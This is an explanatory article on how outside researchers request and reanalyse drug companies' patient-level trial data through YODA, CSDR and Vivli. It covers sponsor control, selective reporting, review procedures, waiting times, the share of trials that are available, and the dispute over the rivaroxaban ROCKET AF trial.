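# Independent reanalysis of drug company trial data through data-sharing platforms

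## What trial sponsors control and what data sharing was meant to check

Clinical trial data-sharing platforms let outside researchers request patient-level records from trials run by drug and device companies. In a clinical trial, volunteers receive a treatment and are usually compared with others who received a placebo or something else. Regulators rely on trials to decide whether a company may sell a product, and doctors rely on them when prescribing it. A trial's sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial and is responsible for it. For a new drug, the sponsor is usually the manufacturer, so the company with the most to gain from a good result also collects and keeps the data and often analyzes them. Three platforms now give outside researchers a way to reanalyze the data: the YODA Project at Yale University, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) and Vivli.

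*Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* describes company involvement that ranges from only supplying the drug for free to running the whole trial and publishing it without an academic author. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 highly cited trials, 303 of them funded by industry alone. Among those 303, only company analysts handled the data in 113 (37%), and the conclusions favoured the sponsor in 279 (92%). The 92% doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, because companies tend to run large trials of drugs that already look promising, successful trials probably attract more citations, and Siena and colleagues counted a trial as favourable even if the good result was only in a subgroup. But readers can't tell from the article alone whether a favourable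 result reflects the drug or the way the data were analysed.

### From the clinic to the journal

The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, traced how trial data get from patients to publication in *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015). The process starts before anyone enrols, when the sponsor writes two documents. The protocol sets out who may join, what they receive and which outcomes count, and the statistical analysis plan sets out how statisticians will analyse those outcomes. Sponsors may amend the plan during the trial, but they should finish it before they learn which patients got which treatment.

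Trial staff then enter the raw data, such as blood pressures, laboratory values, scans and questionnaires, on a case report form for each participant. They enter a weight as measured, but a tumour on an X-ray is entered as somebody's reading of its size, and chest pain may be entered as a heart attack only after a committee has decided that it meets the protocol's definition. The database contains these judgements but not the X-ray, which stays in the hospital's files.

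Data managers next look for missing or contradictory entries and calculate new variables from the existing ones. "Treatment response", for instance, may come from comparing lesion sizes on two scans. They then lock the file, after which nobody may change it. In a blinded trial, they add the codes showing who received which treatment only after locking the file. This locked file is the analysable dataset. Both it and the raw data are individual participant data (IPD), the records of each participant rather than group totals. A sponsor removes names and other identifiers before sharing IPD.

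Statisticians run their analytic code on the locked file. The plan settles many of their choices in advance, but never all of them, and the Institute of Medicine committee pointed out that the rest may be recorded only in the code. The sponsor then reports the results to regulators in a clinical study report, which often runs to thousands of pages with its appendices. The journal article covers a fraction of the dataset in a few pages.

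Readers of the article can't see how the committee ruled on doubtful heart attacks, what the statisticians did about patients who dropped out, or which planned analyses were never published. They can't see simple mistakes either. Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, describe a 2018 trial of a self-management programme for chronic lung disease in which a coding error swapped the two groups, so a harmful programme appeared to help. The trial team found the error during a later analysis and retracted the article ten months after it was published.

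Sponsors also hold contractual powers that published articles rarely mention. In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to get the protocols and agreements of 42 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. Companies fully sponsored 32 of them. The company owned the data in 19 of these 32 trials, and ownership was unclear in the other 13. None of the documents gave ownership to the doctors running the trial. Contracts limited those doctors' right to publish in 29 of the 32, and in 23 the company could stop the trial for any reason. No consent form mentioned the publishing limits. These trials are more than a decade old, but an earlier count of Danish industry trials from 2004 found publishing limits in 41 of 44, so there was no sign of the practice dying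 out. An academic's name on an article is therefore weak evidence that they were free to check it.

### Selective reporting

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of how they turned out. A sponsor can shelve a whole trial, omit a side effect, or replace the primary outcome, the main measure by which the trial was meant to be judged, with one that gave a flattering result. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a prominent article that used six-month results to report that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than its rivals. The protocol had specified one year, and regulators who analysed the one-year results could not confirm the advantage. Readers cannot detect such choices from a published summary alone, because they need a list of everything the trial measured.

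Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues worked at Germany's agency for assessing treatments, which had received full clinical study reports from manufacturers for 101 industry-funded trials. Their 2013 paper, *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, compared these reports with journal articles and public registry entries. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects, while the public sources combined gave it for 39%. For deaths, the figures were 100% and 53%. Fifteen of the trials had no public source. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, a systematic review, found the same pattern. In a typical comparison, 46% of the published versions had information on side effects, against 95% of the unpublished documents for the same studies.

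The gap has probably narrowed. The German study reports date from 1989 to 2010, mostly before a 2007 US law expanded requirements to register trials and post results, and *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project* (Ross, 2024) cites later studies that found less selective publication after the law. Protocols are also easier to find. Siena and colleagues could get the full protocol for 92% of trials funded only by industry, a higher rate than for the other trials, and the analysis plan for 86%. A careful reader can now often spot that a planned outcome is missing, but still can't calculate it or find out how the sponsor arrived at the outcomes that did appear. A study report doesn't fully solve this, since the sponsor writes it and it consists mostly of summary tables, so an independent calculation requires the IPD.

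### Four ways to use the same records

Suppose a company tests a drug for back pain by giving it to 100 people and a placebo to another 100. In each group, 48 people see their pain halve by week eight. But 20 people on the drug quit early, compared with 4 on the placebo, and the company leaves them out of its analysis. It reports success rates of 60% for the drug (48 of 80) and 50% for the placebo (48 of 96).

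An outsider who applies the company's method to the trial data and also gets 60% and 50% has done a reproduction, which shows that the calculations are correct. If the outsider instead counts everyone who quit as a failure, the success rate falls to 48% in both groups and the benefit disappears. This is a robustness check, which applies another defensible method to the same data and question. The term "reanalysis" covers both. Using the placebo patients' data to study how back pain develops without treatment is a secondary analysis, because the trial wasn't designed to answer that question. Most analyses that pool several trials are also secondary analyses.

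The robustness check has shown that the conclusion depends on a decision about dropouts, which the article may have covered in half a sentence. It hasn't proved the company wrong, since some people may have quit because their pain had gone. Burgwinkel and colleagues note that some writers say "replication" where others say "reproduction", and reserve "replicability" for similar results from different data. An archive of old records can't supply that for a single trial.

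What an outsider can check depends on what the company shares. Nisen and Rockhold (2013), in *Access to Patient-Level Data from GlaxoSmithKline Clinical Trials*, listed what their employer, the British drug company GSK, would provide: the dataset as collected (the "raw" dataset), the dataset ready for analysis, the protocol, the analysis plan, the study report and a case report form with notes linking each field to the database. The raw dataset contained readings of scans and heart tracings rather than the originals, though GSK promised to try to find the originals for anyone who needed them. The Institute of Medicine committee thought this reasonable, since routinely sharing every scan would cost a great deal and most researchers would have no use for them. But the committee held that reproducing an analysis requires the analytic code, and included code in its recommended package. Neither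 GSK's list nor the usual Vivli package, as Li, Hill and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Health Data Sharing Platforms*, includes code, so an outsider working from these packages has to rebuild the company's programs from the analysis plan.

### How the platforms came about

YODA came first, in 2011. Its founder, the Yale cardiologist Harlan Krumholz, told the Yale Daily News that a lot of science "gets buried". He gave the example of the painkiller Vioxx, saying that people at its maker, Merck, knew it was harmful before it left the market. YODA began by arranging two independent reanalyses of trials of a bone graft protein for the device maker Medtronic. Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014 and SI-BONE, a small device company, in 2016, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018), which Yale researchers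 wrote with staff of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic. Most of the trials YODA offers today are Johnson & Johnson's. The companies pay the costs, but YODA makes the final decision on every request. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, adds that Johnson & Johnson has no say in what the researchers then publish (FPF, 2023).

CSDR grew out of a site that GSK opened for its own trials on 7 May 2013, with about 200 studies. GSK reported that by the end of November the review panel had received only 16 requests, of which it had approved 12 and refused none. CSDR's *Metrics* (2024) imply 22 proposals for all of 2013. In January 2014 the site reopened as one shared with Roche, Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim and ViiV Healthcare, according to CSDR's *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020). A software company, ideaPoint, owns and operates it, the member companies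 and funders support it, and researchers pay nothing. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, has run the review panel's office since February 2015. Four research funders, including Wellcome, joined in 2018, but the 3,072 studies that CSDR listed in April 2024 came overwhelmingly from drug companies.

In July 2013 the American and European drug companies' associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, published principles under which members would consider requests for IPD, study reports and protocols. The principles took effect in 2014 and are voluntary, but EFPIA and PhRMA's *EFPIA-PhRMA Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2017) reports a survey in which 37 of 44 companies had a procedure for handling requests.

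Vivli, an independent non-profit that grew out of a research centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, opened in July 2018. CenterWatch reported that the Helmsley Charitable Trust paid to finish building it. Unlike the other two platforms, it aimed from the start to accept trials from anyone. Li, who is Vivli's executive director, and colleagues counted 40 contributors in 2022, 25 of them companies and the rest universities, foundations and government platforms. Vivli's *A global clinical research data sharing platform* now gives totals of more than 8,600 trials and 6.4 million participants.

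That same month the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to require a data-sharing statement in every trial report submitted to its members' journals. Trials that enrol their first patient in 2019 or later must also include a sharing plan in their public registration. The rule requires authors to state their intentions but not to share data. Of the 600 articles Siena and colleagues sampled, 478 had a statement and 371 of those promised data, but only 16 trials had data already open to others, including one of the 303 funded by industry alone. For most of the promised data, readers had to apply to somebody who would consider the request, which is why the platforms matter so much for company trials.

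### Two aims

Advocates gave two reasons for sharing trial data. The first was to check sponsors' claims. The Institute of Medicine committee argued that other researchers should be able to test published findings, so that patients aren't treated based on unreliable results. The second was to answer new questions with existing data. Large parts of most trial datasets go unanalysed, and using them gets more value from what volunteers and funders contributed.

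Nearly everyone endorsed both checking companies and advancing science, but with different emphasis. Krumholz talked about buried results. YODA's formal mission begins with advancing science and improving health, and does not mention checking companies. CSDR's 2020 article listed three uses, with checks for publication and reporting bias last. Nisen and Rockhold presented GSK's move to share data as right for science and society, but worried that weak outside analyses could cause false alarms about safety or raise false hopes. They gave this as the reason for requiring researchers to submit a proposal first.

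The two aims require different things from a platform. Someone who doubts a published result needs the data from that particular trial, quite possibly the one its sponsor would least like to see reopened. Someone studying how a disease develops can use any trials that enrolled the right patients, and mostly needs more of them in compatible formats. Platforms tend to publish figures such as the number of trials listed and papers produced. These are relevant to the second researcher, but they could rise for years without anyone repeating a sponsor's main analysis.

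## How a request for trial data is made, judged and granted

An outsider who wants to reanalyse a company's trial data has to explain why. At YODA, Yale decides whether the reason is good enough, while at Vivli the company that ran the trial often decides. The platforms have fairly similar contracts and remote computers for analysing the data, so a sceptic should look first at who can refuse a request.

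### A request through YODA

A researcher who doubts a published Johnson & Johnson result can request the trial's data through YODA if the trial is listed there. Checking earlier research is an accepted purpose, according to the Yale School of Public Health's guide *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, updated in January 2026. The lead researcher must belong to an institution that can oversee research and sign contracts, such as a university, hospital or government agency, so an unaffiliated researcher can't apply alone. The team declares its conflicts of interest, takes training on the data use agreement and submits a plan that names the trials and the intended analysis.

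Several clinical researchers at YODA then read the proposal without seeing who wrote it or who is paying for it. They ask whether the purpose is clear, whether the work would add to general scientific knowledge, and whether the requested data can answer the question. They also consider whether group totals would be enough without IPD. Ross and colleagues describe this as a high-level review rather than a detailed technical one. By August 2018 YODA had rejected none of the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data, though it had sent 36 back for revision. When YODA's reviewers can't judge a proposal's merit, they now consult outside experts and the project's steering committee.

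The company also reads the proposal with names removed. In this "due diligence" step, its staff check whether the trial recorded the necessary variables, whether the files are ready to share, and whether anyone is already doing similar work. Overlap with a company project doesn't block a request. When one team wanted to study why patients had failed screening for cancer trials, the company warned that its trials hadn't always recorded the reason, but the team went ahead. For a trial that isn't yet on the platform, the company's checks also include whether it can legally share the data and how much work the files need. YODA posts the company's assessment publicly, next to the proposal and its own decision.

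### What the researcher signs

After approval, Yale and the researcher's institution sign a data use agreement. Custom contracts can take many rounds of negotiation, so YODA wrote three templates, one each for researchers in the US, in the US government and abroad, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). Researchers promise to keep the data confidential, not to try to identify anyone, and to use the data only for the purpose they described. A researcher who finds a second problem while checking the first would need new permission to pursue it.

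The agreement also bars using the data in litigation or for commercial purposes. A lawyer for injured patients can't use YODA data to build a case, and a manufacturer can't use it to attack a competitor's product, though both have strong reasons to look for errors. Ross and colleagues concede that the boundary is unclear, particularly for commercial use, and that YODA relies on researchers' good faith.

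Researchers must tell the company about any notable safety finding because US law makes the manufacturer responsible for reporting such findings to the regulator. But under this clause, researchers who suspect that a company played down a side effect must give their evidence to that company first. The equivalent clause in CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* is better for checking sponsors because it requires researchers to inform both regulators and the sponsor as soon as they identify a concern.

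Access lasts one year from signature, and YODA can renew it a year at a time. For five years after the project ends, researchers can still access the data to verify what they published and answer questions about it, but not to continue the analysis. This later access is especially valuable for a reanalysis, because the company may dispute the result long after the work is finished.

YODA posts approved proposals in full. Readers can compare a proposal with the eventual article to see whether the outside researchers changed the outcomes they had planned to analyse. The company can also read the proposal, so it knows who is reanalysing its trial, and how, well before any results appear.

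Researchers' last duty is to report their findings. They send YODA their manuscript before publication, and if they never publish, they must still supply a summary for YODA to post. In principle, even a reanalysis that merely confirms the company's result should become public. Many early projects never reached this stage. Joseph Ross, who co-directs YODA, said in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) that researchers often treated the data as an "extra" project and failed to finish. YODA has since stressed the duty to report, and it checks every year whether each team is still working and still needs access.

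### Working in a secure research environment

Approved researchers normally log in to a secure research environment, analyze the data there and export the results, rather than receiving a copy of the data. Johnson & Johnson licenses this platform from an outside provider and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research*, spends a considerable amount on it.

Early users told YODA that the platform was hard to navigate and slow to learn, and that programs sometimes closed without warning and lost their work. They also struggled to load data from other trials, so people who wanted to pool Johnson & Johnson's patient data with another company's had to use group totals instead. By August 2018, 19 of the 82 teams with access had given up. Ross and colleagues attribute this to lack of time, other commitments or too little statistical skill to work on the platform, but don't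 say how many teams gave each reason. Applicants withdrew three more requests because they couldn't download the data.

The first platform had a limited number of "seats" and little storage. Ross said in 2025 that a change of platform had made room for every researcher, though demand for more storage and software was still growing. He didn't say whether the crashes had stopped. The Yale School of Public Health guide lists Stata and R, two widely used statistics programs, among the tools now available, and researchers may upload other approved datasets. If they want another program, YODA asks the company whether that is feasible. YODA considers sending data outside the platform only after every attempt to do the work inside it has failed.

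CSDR's agreement also forbids downloads. Vivli's rules vary more, and Li and colleagues describe a range from downloadable data to data that never leave the secure environment. Pfizer blocks downloads of its trials on Vivli, but says that nobody, including Pfizer, enters a team's workspace without the team's permission. According to Vivli's *How to Access Data for Analysis and Publication Process*, researchers can install R packages from R's main public library themselves, while Vivli's staff install those from elsewhere. The environment is free for 365 days, after which a daily charge applies, according to the data statement in a Roche trial report, *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*.

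These restrictions protect patients, and someone repeating one trial's main analysis can usually work within them. But they make a reanalysis harder to verify, because the team can't publish the dataset with its article or pass it to a colleague who doubts the result. Anyone who wants to check the work has to make their own request for the data.

### Johnson & Johnson's money and YODA's authority

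YODA does seem to have the final say over who gets data. Neither its reviewers nor the company knows who is asking, and a company that disliked a proposal would have to object in a public document. Johnson & Johnson still judges whether it can share a trial that isn't yet on the platform, so the Future of Privacy Forum goes too far when it writes, based on what YODA and the company told it, that the company can't restrict sharing for any reason.

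The companies' funding is more awkward, because YODA's only current partners are Johnson & Johnson and its former consumer health business, Kenvue. If Johnson & Johnson left, YODA would lose most of its trials and probably most of its income. YODA has already had a smaller loss of this kind. Medtronic stopped offering its bone graft data in summer 2015, after nobody had asked for them since January 2014. Medtronic decided how long those data stayed available, although YODA controlled who could see them.

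No published case suggests that funding has swayed a decision on a request, and YODA rejected none of its first 100 applicants. Its dependence on company funding is more worrying for the arrangement as a whole, since a company could decline to renew it after an unfavorable reanalysis. Independence also depends on the researchers. YODA will put them in touch with the company if they want, and two of the early requests became joint projects with Johnson & Johnson. Researchers who accept such help may understand the data better, but their work is no longer an outside check.

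### Who can refuse at CSDR and Vivli

At CSDR, the sponsor first checked that a proposal met its requirements. An independent panel then judged the proposal's scientific merit. The panel had a chair and three members, according to CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter*. It could approve the proposal, decline it, or decline it with advice to resubmit. CSDR's *Review of Requests* rules out any appeal.

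The panel turned away more proposals than the sponsors did. Up to April 2024, according to *Metrics*, it approved 484 proposals and either rejected another 91 or advised resubmitting them, whereas sponsors turned down 26 at the first check. This comparison makes the sponsors look slightly too lenient, because another 134 applicants withdrew or stopped replying during the first check, and some may have been discouraged by the questions they got.

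Many of the sponsors' refusals were mundane. CSDR's *Did Not Meet Requirements* lists ten proposals that did not ask for patient-level data. Four others competed with the sponsor's own publication plan. In another case, Novartis would not share case narratives, scans or the documents behind its committees' rulings on patients' diagnoses and outcomes. Outsiders would need those records to check whether a doubtful heart attack was real, so researchers reanalysing Novartis data had to accept the committee's judgement.

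Vivli sends each request to every company or institution whose trials the researcher wants, and each applies its own policy. A project that needs trials from three companies may therefore get three different answers. Vivli also runs an independent review panel, but contributors choose whether to use it, according to Vivli's *News & Events*. By 1 October 2026, Vivli had recorded 1,054 approvals and 281 denials, and researchers had withdrawn 865 requests.

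Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, tried to repeat the main analyses of trials behind European drug approvals. They asked through Vivli for data from six trials from three sponsors, including one trial that Pfizer had bought. Vivli first told them that Pfizer didn't have the data and sent them to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights to the data. Once that was cleared up, Pfizer refused the request because it saw too little scientific merit in the project. Yet a journal had peer-reviewed the plan before the work began and had agreed in principle to publish the results, and the same project obtained data from three trials through YODA. Pfizer's policy is to forward refusals on merit to an independent panel for a final decision, but Siebert and colleagues report no panel ruling.

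Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests*, which runs to February 2025, has 14 entries for lack of scientific merit, four of them for projects to reanalyse trials or check their integrity. Pfizer and Regeneron both turned down Siebert and colleagues' project on this ground, and Regeneron also turned down a "Randomized Controlled Trial Data Availability and Re-Analysis Project". Daiichi Sankyo refused that second project too, but cited ongoing regulatory activities. The fourth entry concerns a trial held by the Medical Research Council, a British public funder.

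"Scientific merit" is a poor test for a request to reproduce a published analysis, because the project isn't meant to discover anything new and a company can always argue that it adds nothing to knowledge. Siebert and colleagues suspect that sponsors are less willing to share data for this purpose. They cite a survey in which 97% of trialists would share data for a meta-analysis, which pools several trials, but only 73% would for a reanalysis. For a companion project, however, Siebert's group had already secured agreement to share data from 90% of 62 trials picked at random from the three platforms' lists.

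Other reasons on Vivli's list are harder to dispute, such as that the trial never collected the data, that someone could identify a patient, or that the consent forms didn't allow the use. The most concerning reason is competition with the company's own publication plan. It accounts for 19 entries, nine of them from Boehringer Ingelheim. Nearly all the projects refused on this ground were secondary analyses, such as studies of which patients respond best to a drug, but the same rule would let a company delay a reanalysis while it prepared its own papers.

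### Companies moving from CSDR to Vivli

It's unclear whether CSDR still takes proposals in late 2026. The counts on its *Metrics* page stop in spring 2024, although CSDR promised monthly updates, and the newest item on its *News* page is from March 2020.

By February 2025, at least eight of the 13 companies that belonged to CSDR in 2016 were deciding requests on Vivli: Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Daiichi Sankyo, GSK, Lilly, Roche, Sanofi and Takeda. The evidence is thinner for the other five, Astellas, Eisai, Novartis, UCB and ViiV Healthcare. Lilly's change shows up in two articles about the same bladder cancer trial. *Health-related quality of life in the randomized phase 3 study of ramucirumab* directs readers who want the data to CSDR, and the later *Predictive biomarkers for survival benefit with ramucirumab in urothelial cancer* directs them to Vivli. Vivli is therefore the place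 to start for trial data from any of the eight.

The move from CSDR to Vivli has weakened independent review, because a company on Vivli can decide on a proposal by itself, whereas CSDR's panel ruled on every proposal that passed the sponsor's check. Some companies have voluntarily kept independent review. Roche leaves the assessment to the panel that Vivli manages, and Lilly also promises an independent committee. For the rest, applicants have to read each company's policy to find out who will judge their request.

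### How long it takes

Filling in the request form is quick, and the waiting comes after it is submitted. Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues (2020) report in *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* that the form on CSDR took them 30 to 60 minutes and that they found the process intuitive.

| Platform | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| YODA, 2026 | Target, application to decision | 30 days |
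| YODA, 2026 | Target, signed agreement to data | 30 days |
| CSDR, 2018 | Average, submission to access | 200 days |
| CSDR, 2019 | Average, submission to access | 139 days |
| CSDR, 2021 | Median, submission to access (four proposals) | 5.0 months |
| Vivli, Lilly trial | Average, submission to approval | 2–3 months |
| Vivli, Roche trials, 2026 | Usual time to approval | 2–5 months |
| Platforms and direct requests (Siebert and colleagues) | Median, request to data (ten trials) | 253 days |

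CSDR's 2021 median is weak evidence because it is based on only four of that year's 47 proposals. Its breakdown by step is more useful. The sponsor's check took a median of 1.6 months, the panel's review 0.9 and the agreement 0.8. CSDR's figures for preparing the data are inconsistent, with a mean of 0.7 months, a median of 2.6 and a range that begins at 0.7. The averages for 2018 and 2019 probably cover far more requests, though the Wellcome Trust manager who gave them to CSDR said some requests took much longer.

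The newer figures are targets or typical ranges, not measurements. YODA's two targets exclude the time the researcher's institution takes to sign. *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (Clinical Research News, 2017) reported that reviewers read proposals within two weeks, but that approval and access could take up to three months, depending on how fast the institution handled the agreement. The Roche range comes from the data statement of *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a 2026 trial report, and the Lilly range comes from Lilly's bladder cancer article. Both ranges cover only the time to approval, before Vivli's users get any data.

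Siebert and colleagues measured the whole wait from request to receipt of data, which was between 182 and 469 days for the middle half of their ten trials. Their sample is small, mixes requests to platforms with direct requests to companies, and leaves out every request that never produced data. They also admit that their own legal department caused some of the delay. Three of the ten were Johnson & Johnson trials that weren't on YODA's platform when the team first asked for them in May 2020. YODA told them in March 2021 that the data had become available, and the team received the data that October, 17 months after the first request.

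A researcher should probably allow five to eight months for a trial that is ready to share, and well over a year for one that isn't. The older method of writing to the people who ran the trial is less predictable. Ventresca and colleagues sought data from 19 studies of a blood thinner in cancer patients, 17 of them this way, and these took between four months and four years.

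## Which trials are available and which are not

Outsiders can only reanalyse trials that sponsors agree to offer. By October 2026 Vivli listed 8,711 trials, and YODA's list had grown from 270 in August 2018 to more than 500, according to the Yale School of Public Health guide. These totals don't show how many trials are missing. Better evidence comes from researchers who asked for unlisted trials, and from audits that started with a set of important trials and checked which ones outsiders could request.

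Even a listed trial may lack the records a reanalysis needs. Nineteen of YODA's 270 trials came without any individual participant data. *Opening clinical trial data* (Geifman, Bollyky and colleagues, 2015) describes getting cancer trial data within days from another database, Project Data Sphere. But at that time it held data only from control groups, the patients who had received a placebo or a comparison treatment, so researchers could not use it alone to check whether a drug worked.

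### Asking for an unlisted trial

Johnson & Johnson first listed recent trials of its commonly used products on YODA and invited researchers to ask about others. By August 2018 they had asked about 207 unlisted trials, and Ross and colleagues report that YODA could offer 124 of them. These are the reasons for the other 83, some of which had more than one:

- 26 were still running or had finished less than 18 months earlier.
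- 25 were out of scope, such as phase 1 trials, the small early tests that often use healthy volunteers.
- 17 were awaiting regulatory approval of the product.
- 11 involved a partner company that hadn't agreed to share, and for two more YODA sent the researcher to the partner.
- Five had no English documents, and one had data that the company couldn't convert to electronic form.

None of the trials was unavailable because the company couldn't hide patients' identities. About half the reasons were temporary, though a partner's refusal can last indefinitely. YODA has since reassessed and released some of the trials it first found unavailable, and three of the trials that Siebert and colleagues eventually obtained were initially unlisted.

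CSDR's sponsors gave negative answers more often. Between May 2013 and September 2022, researchers asked 12 of them about 1,791 unlisted trials. The company figures in *Metrics* add up to 1,034 negative answers (58%) and 726 positive ones, and most of the other trials were still under assessment. The table leaves out Daiichi Sankyo and ViiV Healthcare, which had fewer than ten trials each.

| Sponsor | Unlisted trials requested | Negative answers | Share negative |
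|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 303 | 86 | 28% |
| UCB | 41 | 13 | 32% |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 74 | 31 | 42% |
| Lilly | 205 | 113 | 55% |
| Novartis | 487 | 298 | 61% |
| Roche | 217 | 148 | 68% |
| Sanofi | 187 | 127 | 68% |
| Takeda | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| Astellas | 99 | 77 | 78% |
| Eisai | 67 | 61 | 91% |

Novartis gave more than a quarter of the negative answers. The percentages show that asking is worthwhile at some companies and close to hopeless at others. But they are a poor way to rank companies by openness, because a company that lists nearly everything leaves researchers only the difficult cases to ask about.

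Vivli members answer such enquiries at their own discretion. Vivli warns that most members won't share data from a trial before its primary completion date, when staff collect the last data for the main outcome. Vivli's published metrics don't count these answers, so nobody can compare companies on Vivli in the same way.

A researcher may also file a full request and only then learn that the company has no right to share the trial's data. In April 2026, Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* had 15 entries for lack of legal authority over the data, 11 of them from Pfizer. Such limits also stop reanalyses. Pfizer refused a request to reanalyse a trial comparing two antifungal drugs, citing legal, contractual or consent restrictions. Regeneron ruled two trials out of scope for a project to reanalyse survival results from pivotal cancer trials, which regulators use to decide on approval.

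### How many important trials outsiders can request

In the largest audit of pivotal trials, *Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines*, Modi, Abuhelwa and colleagues (2022) examined the 115 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between January 2011 and June 2021. They found 304 company-sponsored trials on the drugs' labels, the official product information for doctors. For each trial, they looked for a public statement that researchers could request the data, and wrote to the company if they found none. They counted a trial as unavailable if the company hadn't answered within 120 days.

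Outsiders could request individual participant data (IPD) from 136 of the 304 trials (45%). Public information was enough to determine availability for only 64 trials, and inquiries about the rest typically took six weeks to get a reply. The 168 trials whose IPD were unavailable had enrolled more than 85,000 people.

Among the 20 largest drug companies, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Boehringer Ingelheim, Pfizer and Sanofi each offered more than 75% of their trials. Astellas, Bristol Myers Squibb, GSK, Merck Sharp & Dohme and Teva each offered less than 10%. GSK was in the second group even though it pioneered data sharing and had the lowest refusal rate in the CSDR table, so a company's reputation for openness is a poor guide to whether a particular trial is available.

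Trials of the ten best-selling cancer drugs, where an undetected error could affect the most patients, were less available than the other trials (35% against 49%). Companies offered fewer than 10% of trials for three of these drugs (nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide).

The most common reason for refusal, given for 89 of the 168 trials, was that the trial was still going on. Cancer trials often follow patients for years after the main result is known. According to the public registry, 59 of these 89 had already passed primary completion, and nine had finished entirely. Companies were withholding data from another 21 trials under an embargo after the final completion date. Only six refusals came from companies that don't share individual participant data at all.

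Independent reanalysis therefore tends to come late. Companies offered data from 29% of the trials whose results had been on a drug's label for less than three years, and from 74% of those on a label for more than seven. Some of this gap may reflect differences between older and newer drugs, but long follow-up explains much of it. Modi and colleagues accept that sharing must not jeopardise the collection of long-term results, but argue that companies should release the data behind any result on a label as soon as the drug is approved. This seems right, since doctors are already relying on that result.

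Access has probably improved over time. Modi and colleagues cite a 2016 audit in which about 25% of large heart trials were open to requests, and a 2018 audit in which the figure was 15% for trials two years after publication, with no cancer trials among them. The three samples differ too much to show a precise trend. But companies ignored 36% of the enquiries in the 2018 audit and only 3% in the later one, a difference that is harder to explain by the choice of trials.

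Cancer may also be unusual because of its long follow-up. In *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier study of certain drugs from Roche, Lilly, Boehringer Ingelheim and GSK. It found 512 of 966 registered trials (53%) on CSDR, with the full set of documents and raw data available for 385 (40%). Both studies found coverage of around half, so the trials that matter most could easily be missing. In *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, Naudet, Siebert and colleagues (2021) suspect that small or weak trials are made available while large pivotal ones often are not.

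### A disputed trial behind a cut-off date

Some companies also exclude older trials. This led to a public dispute over ROCKET AF, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban (Xarelto). Bayer makes the drug, and Johnson & Johnson sells it in the US. The trial compared rivaroxaban with an older drug, warfarin, in 14,264 people with an irregular heartbeat. The 2011 results showed that rivaroxaban was no worse than warfarin at preventing strokes and that there was no significant difference in major bleeding. American and European regulators relied on the trial to approve rivaroxaban.

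Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests so that doctors can adjust the dose. In December 2014 a recall revealed that the testing device used in ROCKET AF could give falsely low readings. A low reading suggests that the patient needs more warfarin, and too much warfarin causes bleeding. The device could therefore have harmed the comparison group and made rivaroxaban look safer than it was.

The researchers who had run the trial reanalysed their own data and stood by their conclusions. *Controversy Surrounding ROCKET-AF* (2016) reports that patients with conditions known to interfere with the device bled more, but that the risk was higher on rivaroxaban than on warfarin. One would expect the opposite if the device had made rivaroxaban look better than it was. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, also concluded that the fault didn't change its view of the drug's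 benefits and risks, according to a Bayer statement in Pipeline Review.

Critics wanted an independent analysis of the rivaroxaban trial data. Thomas Marciniak, a former FDA reviewer, told the medical journal BMJ that he wouldn't rely on reanalyses by the trial team, Johnson & Johnson or the FDA, and that only releasing the data would settle the matter. Bayer replied that it had committed to sharing data only for new medicines approved in the US and EU after 1 January 2014, which excluded rivaroxaban, according to Medical Xpress' *Investigation casts doubt over trial used to support top-selling anti-clotting drug* (2016). The BMJ later alleged that Johnson & Johnson's drug business, Janssen, had checked the device's accuracy during the trial without telling Bayer or the trial's safety board, The Pharmaceutical Journal reported.

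The reassuring analyses may well be right, but people with a stake in the trial or the drug's approval produced them, and Bayer's cut-off date kept outsiders from checking them during the dispute. *Controversy Surrounding ROCKET-AF* claims that drug companies refuse to share data on anything approved before 2014, which is too broad, since Johnson & Johnson was already offering older trials through YODA. But under that policy, data from a jointly owned trial can be shared only if both companies consent. Bayer's cut-off date still applies, according to the data statement of a 2026 trial report, *Intravitreal aflibercept 8 mg in patients with neovascular age-related macular degeneration*.

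### What journals can require

Journals can press sponsors to share data because sponsors want to publish. In 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors proposed that authors release individual participant data within six months of publishing a trial's main results. Many researchers objected, citing the cost and the risks to patients, and the committee settled for requiring a data-sharing statement.

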